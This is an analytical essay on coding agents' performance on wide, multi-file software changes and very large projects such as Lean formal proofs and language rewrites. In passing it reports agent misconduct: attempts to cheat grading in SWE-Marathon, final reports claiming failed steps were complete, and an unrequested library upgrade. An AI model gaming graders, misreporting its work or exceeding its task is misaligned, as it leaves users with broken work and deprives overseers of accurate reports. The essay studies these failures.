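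By default, Python reports a missing name only when it runs the line that uses it. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) gives an example from a library that reads schedules. The task was to make the library work under Python 3, which no longer has the function xrange. The developers defined a replacement once for the whole file, while the agent rewrote only the uses that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests. The project later added more code that used xrange, and with the agent's version, 8 of 10 tests then failed in an unrelated task. The comparison is a little unfair, since the later code was written for the developers' version, but a compiler would have reported the missing name immediately.

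If compilers help a lot, agents should do better in compiled languages. The agents that Shi and colleagues tested did resolve more of the C refactorings than the Python ones, but the projects and tasks also differed, so this is only weak evidence. Xu's results suggest that the programming language doesn't determine whether a language server helps, since it helped a great deal on one TypeScript project and not at all on another. The difference came from how distinctive the names were. On the first project, when an agent used text search for a function called parseAccept, only 7% of the places it listed were right, so the language server could correct many errors. For decodeBase64, a more distinctive name in the same project, text search made no false matches and the language server added nothing.

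A cleaner test would give agents the same changes in the same project, with and without a type checker.

### 372 bugs with several edits each

Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran four agents once on each of the 372 Java bugs from *Characterizing Multi-Hunk Patches*. Depending on the agent, 93% to 100% of patches compiled, but the share of bugs fixed ranged from 26% for Qwen Code to 93% for Claude Code. So missed edits that a compiler would report don't explain most of the weaker agents' failures.

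The study scores each fix by its divergence, which rises with the number of hunks and with how much they differ in wording, syntax and file. For example, two hunks with a difference of 0.6 score 0.42, and three with the same average difference score 0.66. Success falls as divergence rises, but the scores of fixed and unfixed bugs overlap a lot. The median was 0.41 for bugs that Codex fixed and 0.51 for those it didn't. The corresponding medians were 0.38 and 0.47 for Gemini CLI, and 0.33 and 0.46 for Qwen Code.

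The distance between the edits gives a more interesting result. The numbers of bugs in the table follow from the study's percentages and totals.

| Where the edits are | Bugs | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One method or class | 59 | 100% | 92% | 44% | 22% |
| Elsewhere in one file | 185 | 94% | 84% | 48% | 31% |
| Several files in one module | 67 | 90% | 91% | 27% | 19% |
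| Distant files or packages | 50 | 92% | 92% | 36% | 24% |
| Scattered across the project | 11 | 82% | 64% | 18% | 0% |

The last row contains only 11 bugs, so its dramatic result may not be reliable. Across all multi-file bugs, Codex fixed 89%, compared with 86% of single-file bugs. Claude Code fixed 90% of multi-file bugs and 95% of single-file ones. The two weaker agents, which ran on small, cheap models, did clearly worse on multi-file bugs. Gemini CLI, one of them, fixed about 47% of single-file bugs and about 30% of multi-file ones.

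By late 2025, strong agents could fix bugs spanning several files about as well as bugs in one file, though they had a lot of help. Nashid and colleagues gave every agent scripts that ran the failing tests and printed the full chain of calls leading to each failure. An agent working against hidden tests doesn't get this dependency information.

### Adding the analysis to the agent

*Architecture-Aware Multi-Design Generation for Repository-Level Feature Addition* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents RAIM, a system that does much of the impact analysis explicitly. RAIM builds a graph around the files that look relevant and searches outward from them in several rounds. The model then proposes five designs, each listing what to modify or create, and turns each into a patch. For every patch, RAIM counts the callers of the changed code and runs both the existing tests connected to it and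 new tests that the model has written. The model uses the results to choose a patch.

Liu and colleagues compared RAIM with Agentless on 114 new features for Python projects. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Agentless completed 2 of the 53 multi-file features (3.8%) and RAIM completed 10 (18.9%). On the 61 single-file features, the success rate was 19.7% with Agentless and 57.4% with RAIM. RAIM's multi-file rate was therefore five times that of Agentless, but only a third of its own single-file rate. Two DeepSeek models did no better on multi-file features with RAIM than with Agentless. Agentless is also a weak baseline here because it has trouble editing several files.

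Removing one part at a time shows where the gains come from. These runs used DeepSeek-v3.2.

| Version of RAIM | Features completed, of 114 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 39 |
| Without the graph search for functions | 34 |
| Without the evaluation of patches | 26 |
| Without several designs | 24 |

The graph search accounted for five features and the extra designs for fifteen. The five-feature figure understates what dependency knowledge contributes, because the version without the graph search still used call links elsewhere, and the evaluation of patches includes impact analysis. That evaluation accounted for 13 features, but it also runs tests, so the experiment doesn't show how much of that gain came from knowing the dependencies.

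An agent also has to track which dependent places it has already updated. RefactorBench, a set of 100 Python refactorings, tested this with models from the GPT-4 era. The baseline agent solved 22% of the tasks from short instructions, while a programmer with five minutes per task solved 87%. No agent solved any task that needed changes in more than six files. Even when longer instructions named all the files to edit, about 44% of the checks for a change found that the agent hadn't edited the target file.

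The scaffold showed the model only its five most recent observations, so on a long task it could no longer see its earlier edits. When Gautam and colleagues added a running summary of every edit, success rose by 43.9% relative to the baseline. Losing track of earlier edits was a weakness at the time, but models with million-token context windows can usually fit the whole record of their edits in context.

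### Graph tools against plain search

The best evidence on current agents comes from experiments that add a dependency tool and change little else. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, gave agents CodeGraph, which looks up pieces of code and their dependencies. Lin and colleagues listed each function's callers in code comments so that ordinary searches would find them. Nashid and colleagues built Maple, which finds classes and methods by name, and tested it on 50 of their bugs. Paipuru (2026), in *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding*, offered Claude Code a graph of which files import or use which others.

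| Agent, model and tool | Measure | Without tool | With tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6, CodeGraph | SWE-bench Verified tasks solved | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Same | SWE-Bench Pro tasks solved | 53.3% | 55.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Qwen 3.5 Plus, CodeGraph | SWE-bench Verified tasks solved | 67.2% | 72.5% |
| Same | SWE-Bench Pro tasks solved | 42.5% | 39.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1-codex, comments | All the right functions in its top five | 61.9% | 63.1% |
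| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Maple | Multi-hunk bugs fixed | 40% | 52% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-Coder-Flash, Maple | Multi-hunk bugs fixed | 22% | 24% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5, file graph | Needed files opened, hidden dependencies | 76.2% | 99.4% |

Apart from the last row, the tools do little for strong models. Lin and colleagues estimate that their comments would increase the share of bugs repaired by about two percentage points. A graph-based agent they tested found the right functions 23.7 points less often than Codex with plain text search. CodeGraph raised costs by up to 28%, largely because its answers were long and some agents used it in addition to their normal searches.

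In Paipuru's experiment, agents skipped a tool like this in 58% of attempts, despite an instruction to use it first. But skipping the tool can't explain the CodeGraph results, because those agents did use theirs, typically two to eight times per task.

Paipuru's result is the best evidence for graph tools, but it is weaker than it looks. The hidden-dependency tasks were chosen because a keyword search on the request wouldn't find the needed files. The agents used the tool in every attempt at these tasks only after Paipuru improved the prompt, so the prompt may explain part of the result. The score counts the files an agent opened, whether or not it edited them correctly. The project also has only about 3,500 lines. In one task, the class BaseRepository gets a new parameter, and the agent has to find the file that creates its objects. According to the graph, that file imports the one containing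 BaseRepository, so a search for the import should find it too.

Text search even has an advantage when the job is to find every use of a function. In *Codebase-Memory* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 answered questions about code in 31 languages. Graph tools were better at ranking callers and finding heavily used functions in 19 languages, while text search was better at listing every call site in 10 languages.

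Xu had agents rename six functions, each used in two to six files. The agents got every rename right with text search and 67% right with a language server, or 83% when the server returned the surrounding code along with each location. One place they missed was a comment, which a language server doesn't count as a reference. However, Xu checked the renames partly by searching for leftover copies of the old name, which favours text search, and an old name in a comment doesn't break a program.

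In another test, Xu asked agents for every call site of five functions. They listed only about two-thirds of the expected places with either tool, and Xu attributes this to a lack of thoroughness. But Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and the much weaker Haiku 4.5 all got exactly the same overall score with text search, and three models are unlikely to be equally careless. The answer key was a language server's list of references, which can include lines that import a function without calling it, so the agents may have been right to leave some out.

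### Links that aren't in the text

Strong models seem to find most ordinary dependencies by searching, so not knowing them is probably a minor cause of failure on changes to a few files. It matters more for weaker models, as the Maple results for Gemini CLI suggest. The question is open for very wide changes, because none of these experiments tried a graph tool on changes like those in LoLBench, where agents did much better once they knew where to work and what to build.

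The dependencies that still cause trouble tend to be those that neither a search nor a basic graph reveals. All four agents failed on ten of the 372 Java bugs, and eight of those ten came from JacksonDatabind, a data-conversion library that supplied only 11% of the bugs. Much of its behaviour depends on labels attached to the code and on types it determines while running. In six of the ten, all the edits belonged in one file, so distance between edits wasn't the problem.

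New features add another difficulty because some of the links don't exist yet. In one task that Liu and colleagues examined, Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, needed a new output format without headers. Agentless wrote the code for the format but never registered it with the part of Pylint that loads formats, so Pylint couldn't use it. A graph of the old code couldn't have shown that link, because creating it was part of the task.

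## Do agents fail at planning the work and checking it?

An agent can open the right files, understand their dependencies, and still deliver a broken change. It may never list all the edits needed, or it may list them but not make them all. It may write a few tests, see them pass and stop. Or it may review its own faulty patch and miss the errors. Any of these would explain why more context and better dependency tools help strong agents so little.

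Most of the new evidence comes from long series of requests, which don't necessarily involve changes across many files. Twenty small fixes over a month, for example, might each touch only one file. The currency change touches many files, but the agent gets the whole request at once and could finish in an hour. In a long series, an agent can break something it built weeks earlier and no longer remembers, which is less likely within one session. A low score on such a series is therefore weak evidence about how the number of files affects agents. But an agent that can't recognise its own mistakes will have trouble with both kinds of work, and this weakness is easy to see in a long series if nobody corrects the mistakes along the way.

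### Twenty requests in a row

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) presents BOBA-Bench, which contains 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. A language model wrote each request from the tests that the developers had added at that point. For each request, the agent starts a new conversation, works on the code left from the previous request, and submits when it considers the request finished. Hidden tests grade every submission, but the agent never learns the result, and the next request follows whether or not the submission passed. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes all of its hidden tests.

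Ten models, all in the same simple scaffold, completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains. Much of the gap arises because a chain contains many requests, and the agent can make a mistake on any of them. If mistakes were independent, an agent that gets 95% of requests right would finish 36% of the chains without a mistake. The actual average was 39%. The 51% is higher because it includes chains in which the agent made a mistake and later repaired it.

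The table shows the same formula's predictions for five of the models. The predictions are rough because the single-request rates come from a sample of points along the chains.

| Model | Single requests completed | Chains without a mistake, predicted | Chains without a mistake, actual | Chains complete at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 49% | 55.8% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.8% | 34% | 50.5% | 61.6% |
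| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2% | 24% | 38.7% | 53.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 95.1% | 37% | 33.7% | 44.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.6% | 33% | 27.5% | 39.2% |

Agents are only slightly more likely to make their first mistake late in a chain of requests than early in it. Averaged over the ten models, the chance was about 4% per request in the first five requests and 5% in the last five.

Cuadron and Gupta blame unnoticed mistakes, and two good comparisons support this. In one, agents attempted the same request on the developers' code and on their own code, which had passed the hidden tests for every earlier request. On average, they did only one percentage point worse on their own code. The comparison excludes 40 to 64 of the 140 projects for each model, because the model never produced enough correct code to build on, so the result may not hold for harder projects. Still, it suggests that agents' code is decent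 to build on when it is correct.

In the other comparison, the agent continued after a mistake that the tests had caught but nobody had told it about. The next request failed 22% to 30% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 4% to 17% after correct work. Some of this gap arises because hard requests tend to follow one another. But when three of the models started the same requests from the developers' code, they failed less often, by 9 percentage points for Claude Fable 5, 15 for GPT-6 Astra and 19 for Kimi K3. The difference for Fable 5 could be chance. Agents also seldom repaired earlier mistakes. Of the tests that failed at some point in a chain, only 27% passed again.

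The most common first mistake was breaking something that already worked, usually something the agent had built itself. In one library for command-line programs, request 8 asked for three decorators, which are labels that add behaviour to a function, and GPT-5.6 built them correctly. Request 9, which started a new conversation, asked for a way to combine them. The agent looked for older behaviour to preserve, saw that the decorators were new, and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve." After its changes, the decorators worked in combination, but two of them no longer worked alone.

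This resembles a failed wide change, since an edit in one place broke behaviour that other code could rely on. But the agent had no memory of request 8 and couldn't see its tests, which a real project would normally have kept. When Cuadron and Gupta left the earlier tests visible, success rose by 4 to 5 points for the two models with clean results. The median request also spanned only three files.

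### Why agents stop

Agents on BOBA-Bench ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but submissions that followed a passing test run failed almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% compared with 8.6%). Agents mostly tested what they had written, so if they misread the request, their tests contained the same misreading. This happened with the plain-text exceptions in one Sentry task.

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tests agents on much bigger jobs. Each of its 69 tasks has 5 to 15 dependent steps, with a limit of two to four hours per step. One task involves writing an interpreter for the Lua language and then updating it for four newer versions of Lua. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of nine models, passed 56.8% of the steps but completed only 18.5% of its attempts at whole tasks. On 38 of the 69 tasks, no model succeeded.

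Time was rarely the problem. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. Zeng and colleagues sorted a sample of the agents' final reports on failed steps:

| Final report on a failed step | Share |
|---|---|
| Says the step is complete and names no problem | 52% |
| Names failing checks or missing features | 26% |
| Gives lack of time as the reason for stopping | 3% |
| No final report | 19% |

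Oddly, the agents in the 26% stopped with a median of 66 minutes left, even though they had detected that something was missing. Working longer might not have helped, though, because failing sessions lasted about as long as passing ones on the same step.

What the agents checked against mattered more. In a task to lay out web pages, only two public tests covered floats, which are boxes that text flows around, but 22 hidden tests did. Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but sized floats incorrectly. Another agent, which was building a mail server, had the official standard in its workspace but violated it by reversing two arguments to match a test the agent had written itself. Successful attempts more often used a check the agent hadn't invented, such as an official test suite or a comparison with the original program. In one migration task, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a library without being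 asked, which sent two web requests to the wrong place. A successful attempt had made the same upgrade, but it compared the result with the original program, saw the difference and undid the upgrade.

Cuadron and Gupta tested judgement directly by having the ten models review finished implementations, half of them right and half wrong. The models were correct 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Seven accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations, while the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the right ones. The test was hard because an agent had already submitted each wrong implementation as finished, so the obvious errors were probably gone. Some of the implementations graded as wrong may also have been right. When a language model reran the doubtful failures on BOBA-Bench, it attributed about one in six of all failures to the tests.

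### Does the code get harder to change?

Agents might also fail later requests because their own code has become messy. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), an agent starts with an empty folder and extends its program over three to eight stages. One program searches Python files at first, then has to support JavaScript and C++, and later three more languages. An agent that writes the first stage for Python alone has to rewrite much of that code. Across 36 problems with 196 stages, the best of 15 models passed 14.8% of the stages, or 28.1% if the tests from earlier stages didn't count. No model completed a whole problem.

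Orlanski and colleagues measure how far a program's complexity has piled up in a few functions. They give each function a mass,

mass = C × √L,

where C is the number of independent paths through the function and L its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with C above 10. Suppose a program has one function with 12 paths and 16 lines, for a mass of 48, and four functions with 4 paths and 9 lines, for a mass of 12 each. Its erosion is 48/96, or 0.5. The agents' programs averaged 0.68, against 0.34 for 473 human projects. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of the human histories. The comparison is rough, since agents were writing new programs and many of the human projects were mature.

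The amount of duplicated code also nearly doubled over a run. Duplication spreads later changes, because the same edit may have to be made in every copy. If an agent had copied the code that sends an invoice into five screens, adding the currency would mean editing all five.

However, messy code probably isn't a major cause of failure over a few dozen requests. Orlanski and colleagues show that quality declines, but they don't show that the decline makes later stages fail. After 14 requests on BOBA-Bench, agents were still about as successful when working on their own correct code as when working on the developers' code.

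### Plans and checklists

If agents lose track of the work, a written plan should help. Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in *Beyond Isolated Tasks*. Each chain in their data set, SWE-STEPS, consists of 3 to 11 pull requests from the same project and edits 17.1 files on average. They ran 15 of the chains in three ways: the agent got each pull request separately, starting from correct code; got them one after another in a shared conversation; or got them all at once, after a planning agent had divided up the work. The table shows how many of the 80 pull requests each model completed.

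| Model | Separately | One after another | All at once, with a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53 | 35 | 36 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 45 | 39 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 35 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41 | 25 | 22 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 35 | 26 | 30 |

Testing on isolated tasks therefore overstated success on connected work, by about 20 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In the shared conversation, nearly half of Sonnet's failures came from working on an earlier request instead of the current one, a problem related to the length of the conversation rather than the number of files involved. The last column is closer to a change spanning many files because all the requirements arrive together, and every model still completed fewer pull requests than when it handled them separately. The plan didn't prevent this, although Shastry and colleagues didn't test a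 version without a plan for comparison.

Orlanski and colleagues did make that comparison. They told three models to write a plan before any code. The code came out cleaner, but the number of stages passed fell from 22 to 16 for GPT-5.3 Codex, from 21 to 19 for GPT-5.4 and from 29 to 16 for GPT-5.5. Some of the drop may be luck, because the results with planning were compared with each model's best run under the ordinary prompt. Even so, they show no clear benefit to correctness.

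A checklist of edits, such as twelve call sites ticked off as each is finished, would address omissions much more directly than a design plan. The closest test is still RefactorBench, where a running record of edits helped older models a lot. None of the current models has had a comparable test on wide changes. A checklist also doesn't help if the agent never acts on it. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, planned both halves of a change and made neither.

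### Telling the agent that it is wrong

Outside feedback has better support. Cuadron and Gupta repeated the chains, but whenever a request failed, they told the agent that verification had failed, without any details, and gave it one chance to repair the work. This raised average chain completion from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. Repairs sometimes did damage too, and the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point rose by 3 to 9 points.

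Naming the failing tests helped more than repeating the bare message. In a separate experiment that continued the original conversation, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 each repaired about 30% of their mistakes after the bare message. They repaired about 46% when the message named the failing tests. Repeating the bare message took about three rounds to reach the same rate, and more than 40% of the mistakes remained after eight rounds. Once an agent had repaired a mistake, it was no more likely to fail the next request than after work that was right from the start.

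False alarms were fairly harmless. When the researchers rejected correct work at random, the work still passed after about 98% of the unnecessary repairs. So a user who opens the refund screen and reports that something looks wrong can help the agent, even without knowing the cause and even if some reports are mistaken. But the messages in these experiments came from hidden tests that covered every request, and few users check that much.

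### Dividing the work among agents

A team of agents could split up a wide change so that no agent has to keep track of all of it, but then none of them might check whether the parts work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low. It couldn't do both, so the researchers looked at which goal the agents sacrificed.

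With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for the two weaker models. Mythos Preview teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing sick patients, and to attempt a fix when they did. Across the five models, single agents' programs caught 24 points more of the cases than teams' programs, but statistically adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points. This is consistent with each agent looking after its own part and leaving the whole to someone else, but doesn't prove that this happened. On a second job, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so a model's gap on one job is a poor guide to its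 gap on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried many remedies. Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. On the sepsis job, telling every coder to take responsibility for safety didn't close the gap. The best remedy combined a written safety specification from the manager with one coder responsible for the whole program and able to edit any file. This brought the teams back to about the single agent's level, except with Opus 4.6 on the recommender.

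The study used only Claude models, and it measured a choice between safety and cost, not whether code was correct. A change spanning many files still has the same gap in responsibility. If one agent edits send_invoice and another edits the refund screen, both can finish their parts while refunds crash. Wang and colleagues also found no overall gain from splitting tasks by repository.

### Omitted edits and wrong edits

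Limited context or poor knowledge of dependencies can cause an agent to omit an edit by keeping it from finding the place that needs one. For strong models on moderately wide changes, this seems to be the smaller part of the problem. Giving agents the right files or places to edit fixed at most about a quarter of their failures, and dependency tools helped even less. In WideSWE, fresh runs completed most of the repositories that the joint runs had left untouched, so the agent evidently could do the work but hadn't treated it as part of the task.

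A clearer example comes from BOBA-Bench, where about 14% of the failures left out something that the request itself had asked for, so the agent didn't need to search any code to know about it. A language model assigned the labels, and they are only approximate. Still, most omissions by strong agents look like poor planning, where planning means deciding what the task includes and keeping track of it until it is done. Search probably matters more for the half-done refactorings that Shi and colleagues found, where the places to edit were scattered over dozens of files, and even more on LoLBench.

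Edits that are complete but wrong need a different explanation. The agent has already found the place and changed it, so more context won't usually help, and fresh runs rarely corrected such edits in WideSWE. Poor knowledge of dependencies accounts for some of them, including the broken decorators. Poor checking explains why the others reach the user, but not why the agent made them. Even when they knew which tests had failed, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 fixed less than half of the failures in one round. Some of the remaining tests were probably unfair, and in other cases the agent presumably didn't know how to write the correct code.

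## When do agents succeed at very large changes?

Agents that overlook one call site in twelve have also written very large bodies of consistent code. The clearest cases are formal proofs, mathematical proofs written as code so that a computer can check every step. Agents have also translated large commercial programs from one programming language to another, though with more help from people.

### Millions of lines of proof

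In August 2026, dozens of agents took 11 days to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic reports that the proof fills 13 million lines of Lean, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who ran the project, contributed little mathematics beyond occasionally telling the agents what to prove soon.

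Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a larger project, completed in October, to rewrite the proof of the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The classification is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which started from a blueprint and finished in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors.

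A team led from Tsinghua University had already formalised four theorems from the same classification. The formalisation has 994,000 lines in more than 850 files, according to a Chinese news report, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026).

| Project | Lines of code | Time | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 11 days | One researcher, occasional instructions |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | 24 days | Staff directed the agents throughout |
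| Four theorems from the classification | 994,000 | About 6 months | People settled doubtful cases |

These projects are enormous, but unlike in the currency change, nearly all the code is new, and code that uses a theorem relies only on the theorem's statement. An agent can replace a 400-line proof with a completely different one without changing anything else, as long as the statement stays the same. This is like making send_invoice in the billing program faster without changing its arguments. A formal proof therefore has a huge number of dependencies but seldom needs the same change in many places at once.

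Correcting a shared definition can break any proof that uses it. The Tsinghua system ran independent tasks in parallel but made changes with possible global effects one at a time. It still finished 4.2 times as fast as it would have without parallel work.

### Keeping track of what is left

Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat failed even though they also used Lean, so a good checker wasn't enough by itself. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Only about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, came from those attempts.

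The project succeeded after Peng moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that his group at Columbia University had helped build. Prove2Me keeps a graph of theorem statements, with links showing which statements each proof relies on. An agent picks an unproved statement, proves it and moves on, so it doesn't have to keep track of the rest of the project. The platform also stores statements and proofs in separate files and describes each statement in ordinary language, which lets agents find and reuse earlier work.

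This is the running list of remaining work that agents lack when they forget the refund screen. Anthropic changed other parts of the set-up too, so the graph may not be the only reason for the success. A later run suggests that the particular platform isn't essential. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how 1,000 agents reproduced the proof using general tools and a shared database. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that this took 30 hours.

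Fixed statements also make cooperation easier, because a request to prove one is very well defined. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to act as long-lived colleagues with no clear hierarchy.

### What a complete checker does to the odds

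A checker is exact if it never rejects correct work, and complete if it never accepts faulty work. Suppose an agent gets each part of a job right 90% of the time and tries again whenever the checker rejects a part. If the checker catches 95% of faulty parts, then out of 1,000 attempts, 900 are right and pass, 95 are wrong and get rejected, and 5 are wrong and slip through. So 900 of the 905 accepted parts are right, or 99.4%. In general, if q is the chance of getting a part right and c is the share of faulty parts that the checker catches, then

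P(an accepted part is right) = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − c)).

Raising this probability to the power of the number of parts gives the chance that the whole job is right, if mistakes are independent and the agent can eventually do every part.

| Parts in the job | No checker | Checker catches 95% | Checker catches everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99.4% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 90% | 100% |
| 1,000 | Practically 0 | 0.4% | 100% |

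A checker that catches 95% of mistakes is excellent for a 20-part change but nearly useless for a 1,000-part one. If the checker catches every mistake, a larger change only takes longer and costs more. The Fermat agents produced about six billion output tokens, which would cost $240,000 at the list price of Claude Fable 5.2, not including input tokens.

Lean comes very close to the last column. When an agent changes a definition, Lean rechecks the proofs that depend on it and reports each one that no longer works. It's also stricter than human readers. Axiom's project found 34 noteworthy places where the published proof of the classification needed correcting or rerouting, though specialists had relied on it for decades.

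However, Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. For Fermat this is a small problem, because the final statement is short and Anthropic confirmed that it matches the one in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean proofs. The classification needs more care, because its statement covers 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions, and somebody has to check that the definitions are right. Even so, people only have to read a tiny part of the 43 million lines to know what they prove.

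### One script instead of 400 edits

An agent can also reduce the number of chances to go wrong. Suppose the billing program had 400 call sites instead of 12. The agent could edit them one by one, or it could write a short script that does the following:

1. Parse every file into a tree of functions, calls and arguments.
2. Find each call to send_invoice. Searching the tree skips old comments and the unrelated resend_invoice.
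3. If the surrounding code has a customer record, add that customer's currency to the call.
4. Otherwise, leave the call alone and print its location.

Suppose the script updates 390 calls and prints the other 10. The agent has to get 11 decisions right, one for the rule and one for each exception. At 95% per decision, it succeeds 57% of the time. If it had to decide all 400 calls separately at the same rate, it would succeed about once in a billion attempts. This is probably why agents did slightly better on the largest refactorings in SWE Atlas, many of which were mass renames.

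If the rule is wrong, all 390 edits are wrong. That is often better than a few scattered mistakes, because an error repeated 390 times is easy to notice, and correcting the script fixes every copy. The greater danger is a place that needs editing but that the rule doesn't describe. The script above would miss the nightly job's list of arguments, because that list isn't a call. NASA's 244-file change looks well suited to a script, but a script that ignored the templates would still fail.

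Scripts help when the edits are nearly identical, so they can't explain why agents succeeded at the formal proofs, where most theorems need their own argument. A checker helps even when every part is different.

### Moving a program to another language

Ordinary software has no check as complete as Lean, but in a rewrite, the old program can serve as a partial check because it shows what the new one should do.

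*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes how GitHub rewrote the software that runs its coding agent in 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub writes that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, an average of more than 6,000 lines per pull request. GitHub connected the old and new code so it could replace the program piece by piece while still releasing new versions, and it used automated tests and human reviewers. People were therefore much more involved than in the Fermat project, although that project was about 16 times as large.

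Anthropic rewrote its Messages API, the service through which customers and its own apps reach Claude, from Python to Rust. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week, but it was harder to show that the new version behaved like the original, because users of a live service often rely on quirks that no test covers (Anthropic, *Migrating our Messages API to Rust*, 2026). Anthropic used the existing Python version as the reference, and teams of agents found and fixed the differences. Smith (2026), in *Anthropic's Rust Rewrite Shows Where the Real Work in AI-Driven Migrations Lives*, concludes that writing code is becoming easier than proving that it works.

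Running an old program shows what should happen for any request that someone tries, but not which requests are worth trying. The old program also can't be used to check new behaviour. For example, the old billing program has never produced an invoice in dollars, so there is nothing to compare a new one against.

### Whole programs under test conditions

Two benchmarks test work on this scale without human help. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a working program and its documentation, but no source code, and requires it to write a program that behaves the same way. The 200 original programs have a median of 50 files and 8,635 lines. In May 2026, none of the nine models tested passed every hidden test for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs.

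Strict scoring explains part of this. The median program has 770 tests, so an agent that passed each one with 99.9% probability would pass them all only 46% of the time if the results were independent. The tests were also hard to anticipate, since the agent that wrote them could read the original source code. But the models also stopped well before the 1,000-step limit. Opus 4.7 averaged 93 model calls per program and GPT-5.4 only 16, though both could have kept running the original program to compare results.

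The models tended to put everything in one large file, while the developers had used dozens, so keeping many files consistent was probably not the models' main difficulty. They had to find out everything the program did, and they didn't explore it for long enough.

Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, set 20 tasks that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours each, such as porting Kubernetes to Rust. Thirteen combinations of model and scaffold made five attempts at every task, with limits of 2 to 10 hours. None succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts. Most tasks came with some visible checks, while stricter hidden ones decided the result. Desai and colleagues sorted 526 failures from about half the tasks:

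| Main reason for failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The submitted code didn't work | 42% |
| The agent ran out of time | 31% |
| The agent tried to cheat the grading | 15% |
| The agent stopped too early | 8% |
| The agent checked its work poorly | 4% |

The last row understates the role of checking, because Desai and colleagues found signs of weak checking in 524 of the 526 failures. But almost any agent that submits broken code could have tested it better, so only a comparison with the successful attempts would show whether weak checking was more common in the failures. The time limits may also have hurt performance, since nobody told the agents how long they had.

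Both sets of results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so current agents probably do better.

### The projects nobody announces

Desai and colleagues cite an Anthropic post about a C compiler built by a team of agents and a Cloudflare post about rebuilding Next.js, a web framework, in one week. Their own tasks include both jobs. Published successes like these show that agents can do such jobs with enough attempts, time and human help. They don't show how often agents would succeed, because companies choose which projects to write about, whereas the benchmarks count every attempt.

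*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists five recent company rewrites, two of which, at Shopify and Discord, were still under way. Companies that abandon a rewrite have little reason to publish the story. GitHub and Anthropic also sell coding agents, so they gain from success stories. This bias toward published successes matters less for judging the formal proofs themselves, because anyone can check them by running Lean, but readers still can't see how many other proofs agents attempted and didn't finish.

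### How much everyday software qualifies

The size of a change mostly stops mattering when three conditions hold. The work must follow one rule or divide into parts with fixed boundaries. Something must keep an accurate list of the work that remains. And the agent must have a check it can run that catches nearly every mistake, and enough time to act on the results.

| Change | One rule or fixed boundaries? | Does a check catch nearly everything? |
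|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem in Lean | Yes | Yes, once the statement is right |
| Rename a function in a compiled language | Yes | Mostly |
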